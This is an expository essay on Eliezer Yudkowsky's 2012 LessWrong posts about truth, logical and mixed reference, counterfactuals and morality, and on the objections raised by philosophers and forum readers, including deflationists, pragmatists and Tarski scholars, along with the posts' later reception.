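Yudkowsky concludes that the axioms of arithmetic specify what the word "number" refers to, rather than being assumptions about numbers, and that 2 + 2 = 4 follows from them. He suggests calling such a sentence "valid", to distinguish this from the way a belief about the universe is true. Two apples and two more make four because apples in a bowl happen to obey the axioms, while clouds don't, since two of them can merge into one.

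The economist Steven Landsburg replied on 14 November in *Accounting for Numbers* (2012). He argued that no mechanical rules of proof capture everything that follows from second-order axioms, so people must understand what the axioms mean before they can say what follows from them. He added that the proof that the axioms describe only one structure relies on set theory, so Yudkowsky had at best replaced a puzzle about numbers with one about sets. Landsburg prefers the Platonist view that numbers are "out there" and that people know them directly by intuition. In the LessWrong discussion *Steven Landsburg Accounting for Numbers response to EY*, one reader thought Landsburg was right and that the problem was still mysterious, while another thought he undervalued what second-order arithmetic explains.

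Landsburg's objections are strong if Yudkowsky meant to explain what numbers are, but they are weaker against his claim that axioms distinguish numbers from other things one might be talking about. But Platonism doesn't explain how we could intuit things that have no effects, which was the puzzle Yudkowsky started from. He also leaves open why logic gives the same answer every time.

### Two piles of apples

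Many statements are partly about the physical world and partly about mathematics. *Mixed Reference*, which Yudkowsky posted on 5 December, begins with a pile of two apples and a pile of three on a table. Consider the statement that the product of the numbers of apples in the two piles is six. It doesn't describe a group of six apples, because the table holds only five. It isn't pure arithmetic either, because taking an apple away would make it false.

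To find out whether the statement is true, one traces the experience of seeing apples back to the table, sorts the matter there into apples and everything else, and counts the apples in each pile. The counts are 2 and 3, and the number axioms give their product, 6. The statement is true of any possible two-pile table with 2 and 3 apples or with 1 and 6, and false of any other two-pile table. Whether it is true therefore depends on both the causes that determine which table the speaker means and the arithmetic that determines which tables would make it true.

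Yudkowsky conjectures that everything meaningful can eventually be expressed as some combination of physical and logical reference. He calls this the Great Reductionist Thesis, and it is the sequence's answer to the third meditation. When a reader asked how confident he was, he gave about even odds that the project would succeed as he had described it. Another reader asked why there should be two kinds of reference, and he replied roughly that these two were crisp and that no proposed third kind had been.

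A third reader asked whether the thesis met its own standard, a question that had also troubled the verificationists. Yudkowsky thought it could. The thesis would combine a logical description of a class of possible universes with a claim that the real universe belongs to that class.

In the same comment he said he didn't want to dismiss talk of time travel as noise, even though causal diagrams contain no loops. This meets the requirement not to rule out anything that might be true, but it makes the rule much looser than the one he proposed in October. He admitted that almost anything he could imagine a computer representing would confirm the thesis if it turned out to be real.

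### Truths with nothing to match

A commenter on *The Useful Idea of Truth* objected in October that mathematical truths, modal truths (about what is possible or necessary) and normative truths (about what people should do) don't seem to match anything in the territory. The sequels partly answer this objection for mathematics by explaining how people can talk about numbers without any causal contact with them, but they don't explain what sort of thing a mathematical structure is.

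*Mixed Reference* deals with one kind of modal truth, statements about what would have happened. Most people accept "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, someone else did", because somebody shot him. They reject "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, someone else would have", although there is no universe in which Oswald didn't shoot to compare it with. Yudkowsky's solution is to take a causal diagram of the actual world, cut the arrows that lead into Oswald's shot, set the shot to "didn't happen" and work out the consequences. If the diagram contains no conspiracy with a second gunman, nobody shoots Kennedy and the "would have" sentence is false. Its truth depends on both the actual world and a logical operation, which makes it another mixed statement.

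That works for questions a causal diagram can answer, but it doesn't explain what makes it true or false that the laws of physics could have been different. Yudkowsky complains that philosophers appeal to what is conceivable without reducing conceivability to physics and logic. Yet five days later, in *By Which It May Be Judged*, he writes that the mark of a logical validity is that nobody can concretely picture a coherent world where it is false.

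That post is about normative truths. Three people come across an unclaimed pie at the same moment. Zaire wants all of it, but Yudkowsky says a third each is fair. He treats fairness as a logical function that takes the situation as input and outputs a division, much as multiplication took in the apples and gave out six. If Zaire uses "fair" for some other function, Zaire is talking about something else. Yudkowsky extends this to right and wrong in general. No change to the physical world would make it right to slaughter babies, so he infers that rightness is logical and not physical. An agent that cared only about making paperclips wouldn't be mistaken about what is right, because it would be calculating something different.

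The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci (2013), in *LessWrong on morality and logic*, agreed about the pie but not that morality is logic "all the way down". Logic needs starting points, and he thinks the judgement that life matters more than paperclips comes from human biology. A commenter on his blog replied that Yudkowsky could accept this, since biology explains why people care about one logical function and not another. Pigliucci didn't see how that was consistent with "all the way down". The commenter's reading makes better sense of the post. On that reading, Yudkowsky can explain how "a third each is fair" is true once "fair" has a definite meaning, but he doesn't give Zaire a reason to divide the pie that way. He also concedes that he knows no way to explain his view of morality that reliably convinces people.

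Another commenter on *The Useful Idea of Truth* answered the objection with the philosopher Michael Lynch's theory, which defines truth by the role it plays. If a belief is true, things are as the believer takes them to be, it is correct to hold the belief, and the belief is a worthy goal of inquiry. Lynch argues that different properties can play this role in different subjects. The property may be correspondence with the world in science and coherence with the rest of a theory in mathematics, so 2 + 2 = 4 could be true without corresponding to anything. He gives a similar account of morality.

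Yudkowsky may be closer to Lynch than he appears, although he keeps correspondence throughout and varies what a statement has to correspond to. Ulatowski argues in *Is Correspondence Truth One or Many?* that philosophers who extend correspondence to cover numbers and Sherlock Holmes end up with several relations under one name. By that standard Yudkowsky has at least two, one that depends on causes and one that depends on axioms. The apples example, however, is awkward for Lynch, because "The product is six" is about both arithmetic and a table. He has to say whether coherence, correspondence or some combination of them makes it true, whereas Yudkowsky at least gives a procedure for working it out.

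## 2012 to 2026: objections from philosophy and the post's later use

Yudkowsky believes he is explaining the correspondence theory in *The Useful Idea of Truth*, but readers who knew the philosophical literature asked whether the post really does so. It uses Tarski's T-schema, which nearly every theory of truth accepts, to move from the example of Sally's marble to the word "truth".

### Tarski's test and Tarski's definition

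The post originally said that Tarski had "defined" truth through an endless family of T-sentences, which are sentences that fit the T-schema. A commenter replied that Tarski used T-sentences to test definitions of truth. A proposed definition passes if all the T-sentences follow from it, because it then applies "true" to exactly the right sentences. A theory can pass this test without being a correspondence theory.

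One could still take the whole list of T-sentences as the definition. The commenter compared this to defining "Emperor of Rome" by listing everyone who held the office. The list is correct, but it makes it impossible by definition for Julius Caesar to have been emperor. The commenter also gave an example of a T-sentence that holds in the actual world without capturing what the sentence means. In a language where "snow is white" means that grass is green, the sentence is true and snow is white, so the T-sentence holds. But if all the grass turned red, the sentence would become false while snow stayed white.

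Tarski did give a definition of his own, in "The Semantic Conception of Truth" (1944). It rests on a relation called satisfaction, which holds between objects and phrases with a gap, such as "x is white". Snow satisfies that phrase and coal doesn't. Further rules cover longer phrases. An object satisfies "x is white or x is black" if it satisfies at least one of the two parts. In a world that contained only snow and coal, both objects would satisfy the longer phrase, so "everything is white or black" would hold. That last sentence has no gap, so either all objects satisfy it or none do. Tarski calls a sentence true if all objects satisfy it.

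These rules derive the truth of long sentences from the satisfaction of short phrases, but they don't explain what it is for snow to satisfy "x is white". The commenter thought this made Tarski's theory fairly unhelpful. They pointed to the philosopher Hartry Field, who had criticised Tarski at length and discussed filling the gap with a causal theory of reference. On that theory, "electron" refers to electrons because of causal connections between electrons, the physicists who introduced the word and the people who use it now.

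Yudkowsky thanked the commenter and changed "defined" to "described". He added that Tarski's theorems were a lot more complicated, but that going into them might distract from the main text.

The edit corrects the history but doesn't fill the gap. A deflationist can agree to Yudkowsky's definition of a true belief in terms of possible worlds. A correspondence theorist also has to explain why a certain pattern in Sally's brain has the basket world as its truth-condition rather than the box world. Another commenter asked for an explanation of how words connect to the world, and the post doesn't have one. The chain of causes from shoelace to brain explains how a belief comes to be accurate, not how it gets its truth-condition. Yudkowsky took up that question eighteen days later in *Causal Reference*. The October post is therefore best read as a statement of the correspondence view that doesn't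 yet explain its central relation.

### Doing without the word "true"

Deflationists don't think a theory of truth needs any such relation. Six days after Yudkowsky's post, Pollock (2012) defended the minimalist version of their view in *The p, the whole p, and nothing but the p*, published on Pigliucci's blog. Pollock credited the logician Gottlob Frege with the observation that calling a claim true adds nothing to it, and concluded that the T-schema is all there is to say about the nature of truth.

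He thinks people still use the word because it is good shorthand. Suppose he wants to say that the Governor General said something false in a speech. Without "false", he would have to repeat every claim in the speech and then deny that they all hold. "Always tell the truth" would become "For all p, say 'p' if and only if p".

When a reader asked how this differed from correspondence, Pollock answered that the correspondence theory assumes more than it needs to. He thinks idealists are wrong to say that there is no world outside minds, but on the correspondence theory "idealism is true" seems to mean that the absence of an external world matches the external world. That would make idealism nonsense rather than just a mistake. The reader had understood correspondence as a match with whatever exists, mental or otherwise. That reading avoids the problem and also fits Yudkowsky's definition.

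Another reader raised the sentence "This sentence is not true". Under the T-schema, it is true if and only if it is not true. Pollock admitted he was still thinking about it. The sentence is a problem for anyone who accepts every instance of the schema, including correspondence theorists. One commenter thought it was worse for deflationists, who do have less to rely on because the schema is their whole theory.

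Yudkowsky had already said how far he agreed with deflationism. In *Rationality: Appreciating Cognitive Algorithms*, posted on 6 October, he recommends removing "true" from sentences as an exercise, as the first post had done with "the sky is blue". If "the Democrats will win the election" feels different from "I believe the Democrats will win the election", he takes that as a warning that the speaker may not expect what they profess.

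But Yudkowsky says the exercise of removing the word "true" fails on "True beliefs are more likely to make successful experimental predictions", because that sentence is about maps and territories in general. Replacing "true beliefs" with "accurate maps" only renames the concept. In a comment he adds that deflationists think every use of "true" can be removed, and that he denies this in his sequence.

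Pollock's "for all p" suggests that this use can be eliminated too. For example, if Jane believes that the bridge is open, she is more likely to reach the airport on time if it is open than if it is closed. In general, for any p, if she believes that p, what she expects as a result is more likely to happen if p than if not p. This rule has much the same content as Yudkowsky's sentence, and the same exceptions, without using the words "true", "accurate" or "correct".

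The rule sounds odd because of the bare "and p". In "for any bridge, it has two ends", the pronoun "it" stands for a thing. The second "p" stands for a whole sentence, and English has no everyday pronoun for that, so people say "and what she believes is true". Deflationists think this is what the word "true" is for.

They can treat the value of truth the same way. *The Practical Bearings of Truth as Correspondence* (Kaspers, 2023) describes how the deflationist Paul Horwich does it. Horwich starts with the claim that it is desirable to believe that *E* = *mc*² if and only if *E* = *mc*². By the T-schema, he can replace the second half with "the proposition that *E* = *mc*² is true". He can then generalize that it is desirable to believe a proposition if and only if it is true.

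This removes much of the support that the argument from usefulness seemed to give the correspondence theory. Yudkowsky showed that his isolated AI needs some way to generalise about its beliefs and the things they are about. A deflationist can accept that and add that "true" is merely the tool for making such generalisations. One LessWrong reader, comparing the post with Pollock's essay, thought the real difference was in the two men's aims. Minimalists treat the generalising use as a linguistic convenience, whereas Yudkowsky wants to discuss how people come to have accurate beliefs.

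His advice about that applies in either wording. His example is CSICOP, a committee of sceptics that investigated whether the position of Mars at someone's birth affects their chance of becoming a famous athlete. Critics accused the committee of agreeing to a test and then finding reasons to reject a result that favoured the astrologer. Yudkowsky is almost certain that astrology is false, so he thinks the committee reached the right conclusion. The accusation still bothers him, because people who discard unwelcome results will go wrong on other questions. A deflationist has as much reason as he does to worry about this habit.

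The two sides still disagree about whether anything deeper explains the rule about Jane. A deflationist can explain each case separately, for example by saying that Jane got across because the bridge was open. But "she believes that the bridge is open" already assumes that something in her brain is about the bridge. Both sides have to explain how it can be, but the deflationist doesn't count that explanation as part of a theory of truth. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post saw so little conflict between the two views that they asked to be counted as a "correspondence deflationist".

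### Models compared with models

In March 2015 a LessWrong user called PeerGynt asked for the best case for theories of truth other than correspondence. Another user, "pragmatist", answered the same day with *Why I Reject the Correspondence Theory of Truth*. The critique begins with two ways of judging a model, by its usefulness and by its accuracy. Usefulness depends on the job. Newton's mechanics may suit a cannon designer better than relativity because the calculations are easier, while a GPS designer may need relativity. Accuracy isn't supposed to change with the job. Correspondence theorists identify truth with accuracy, and pragmatist argues that nobody can make the comparison this requires.

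Somebody who says that a portrait has the scar on the wrong cheek is comparing the portrait with the face as they see it, which is also a picture, built by the brain. A psychologist who says that two colours look the same but really differ is comparing what people see with instrument readings, which rest on scientific models of light. In each case people treat one model as reality and check another against it. The critic concludes that such checks can show only that models agree with one another. That isn't enough for truth, because the models of a person hallucinating in a void could agree perfectly.

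The critic then considers whether causes could supply the link to the world, and takes this to be Yudkowsky's view. The critic objects that the Sun helped to cause Ptolemy's mistaken beliefs about its motion. Causes simply have effects and cannot be good or bad as representations can. To pick out the causal links that produce accurate beliefs, one would again need to compare beliefs with the world directly. In the critic's opinion, only practical success is left, and if anything deserves the name "truth", it is this. People act on their models and meet resistance, and that is all that can be said about reality apart from any model.

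The first commenter to respond didn't see why a definition has to provide a test. Either it rained where London now stands on this day 20,000 years ago or it didn't. A belief that it rained is true if it rained, even though nobody can ever check. Another commenter argued that if a person's perception matches the world and their theory matches their perception, the theory can also match the world, within limits, whether or not they can prove that their perception is accurate. Someone who can't prove this may still have knowledge, but can't know that they have it.

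The first commenter also pointed out that people learn whether they have succeeded through models too. The critique's own example illustrates this. To find out which of several models best keeps people alive, its author imagines making groups of graduate students live by each one for 30 days and then checking which group has the most survivors. Somebody has to look at the students to count them, which is no more direct a contact with reality than looking at a face, so if reality can constrain actions, it can also constrain measurements.

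In 2012, Pollock raised another objection to calling success "truth". A person can sensibly say "I know it's useful to believe this, but is it true?", and the question would make no sense if usefulness and truth were the same. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth*, few people today would equate the two, though philosophers still defend other pragmatic theories.

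The Ptolemy example is harder to answer, but it is a stronger objection to a theory of representation than to Yudkowsky's definition of truth. If Sally guesses correctly where the marble is, her belief is true by his definition, whatever caused it. He brings in causes to explain why looking works better than guessing. The objection does apply to *Causal Reference*, where he uses causes to explain what a thought is about.

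Philosophers have tried to explain representation in terms of causal relations while allowing for error. A commenter on *The Useful Idea of Truth* recommended Fred Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, which borrows from Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication. For Dretske, one system carries information about another when its state depends on the other's in a lawlike way. The light that reached Ptolemy depended on the Sun's direction in the sky, which he could predict well. But it would have looked much the same whether the Sun circled the Earth or the Earth spun and circled the Sun, so seeing the Sun rise gave him no information about which was happening. His evidence therefore supported his beliefs about the Sun's direction but not his belief that it circled the Earth.

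It doesn't explain how Ptolemy could have a false belief at all, which is the same disjunction problem as in the example of the goat and the shepherd's bucket. Dretske proposed that a concept gets its content during a period of learning, when somebody corrects the learner's mistakes, and that later uses can be wrong. Critics replied that learning has no clear end, and that a learner who never met a goat during the lessons might have called one a sheep if they had. The Ptolemy objection is the best part of the 2015 critique. It shows that causation alone isn't enough for representation, but leaves open whether causation plus something else would be.

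### Truth as a shared aim

Pragmatists also ask what good it does to aim at truth if nobody can see the target. Kaspers replies that aiming at truth is useful even by the pragmatists' own standards. He uses the philosopher Huw Price's example of the Mo'ans, an imaginary people who assert only what they sincerely believe and have good evidence for, but have no further standard of truth. When two Mo'ans disagree and both have followed these rules, neither sees anything wrong, much as people don't mind liking different foods. People who aim at truth assume that at least one side is mistaken, so they have a reason to keep arguing and share their evidence.

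That habit is valuable in science, because a belief that works for one person usually works for everyone. It would be wasted effort in deciding whether pistachio ice cream is tasty, since eating more of it won't bring people to agree. Kaspers therefore thinks that only shared inquiry aims at truth.

He also considers a weaker standard, such as defining truth as whatever would survive all further scrutiny, but two incompatible theories might both survive. Overconfident scientists could then decide that the investigation was finished and ignore their opponents, although nobody ever knows that it is. Kaspers prefers the rule that at most one side of any such disagreement is right, whatever the evidence eventually shows. Under this rule, truth can go beyond all the evidence, as the correspondence theory says.

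Kaspers doesn't discuss Yudkowsky, but his argument adds to the second meditation by describing a benefit that takes at least two people, whereas Yudkowsky's AI works alone.

A deflationist can reply that if one astronomer says a star has a planet and another says it doesn't, logic and the T-schema already imply that one of them has said something untrue. Kaspers objects that the same reasoning applies to the disagreement about ice cream, so the T-schema can't explain why people treat the two disagreements differently. But the meaning of "tasty" may explain the difference. If it means something like "tasty to me", the two eaters never contradicted each other, and astronomy doesn't need a special kind of truth. Assuming that truth is correspondence could also be useful even if the assumption is false. Kaspers argues that pragmatists can't call it useful but false without relying on the external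 standard they reject, but other philosophers can.

The philosopher Shamik Dasgupta argues in a 2025 draft against valuing truth for its own sake. Like Kaspers, he addresses the general question. His conclusion would do little to undermine Yudkowsky's post, which recommends true beliefs for their practical benefits, such as getting people to the airport and keeping them from walking off cliffs.

### Readers and later use

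In the PhilPapers surveys of 2009 and 2020, about half of professional philosophers accepted or leaned towards the correspondence theory, and about a quarter favoured a deflationary theory. Correspondence is the most popular view but is well short of a consensus, although Yudkowsky had suggested that it was close to a solved problem in philosophy.

The post has been widely read and much debated on LessWrong. By May 2026 it had 204 points from readers' votes and 549 comments, many of them complaints about the post-utopians. Among the posts on LessWrong's *Map and Territory* page, only *By Which It May Be Judged*, Yudkowsky's post about the pie and morality, had more comments. The 2015 critique had 29 points and 32 comments.

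The post's effect on how people on the forum think is harder to judge, because they had already been using the phrase "map and territory" for about five years. The earlier essay "The Lens That Sees Its Flaws", from September 2007, had 474 points, more than twice as many as the 2012 post. The 2015 book *Rationality: From AI to Zombies* collects essays that Yudkowsky wrote between 2006 and 2009. It contains "The Simple Truth" but not the 2012 post, so readers who know his ideas only from the book learned them from the earlier work. One commenter in 2012 thought the new post considerably better than "The Simple Truth".

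Links are better evidence because they refer to this particular post. *The Useful Idea of Truth* has a little over fifty links from elsewhere on LessWrong and from its sister site, the Effective Altruism Forum. Most are in comments, and about two-thirds date from before 2015. Five are in Yudkowsky's sequels to the post. In October 2014 someone shared the first of three parts of an animated video based on the post. In February 2017 a discussion group in Baltimore announced a meeting on the usefulness and meaning of "truth" and linked to both the post and the 2015 critique.

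Later links to the post are fewer. Joe Carlsmith's essay "Deep atheism and AI risk" (January 2024) links to it, as does Gunnar Zarncke's very short post "When 'HDMI-1' Lies To You" (October 2025). A link shows that a writer thought Yudkowsky's post worth reading, which is weaker evidence of influence than an argument that depends on it.

The companion post about removing "true" and "rational" from sentences, *Rationality: Appreciating Cognitive Algorithms*, may have had more effect on the forum's habits. The May 2023 "New User's Guide to LessWrong" links to it. In the post, Yudkowsky says a rationalist respects the processes of finding truth, since all too many people already respect "the Truth".
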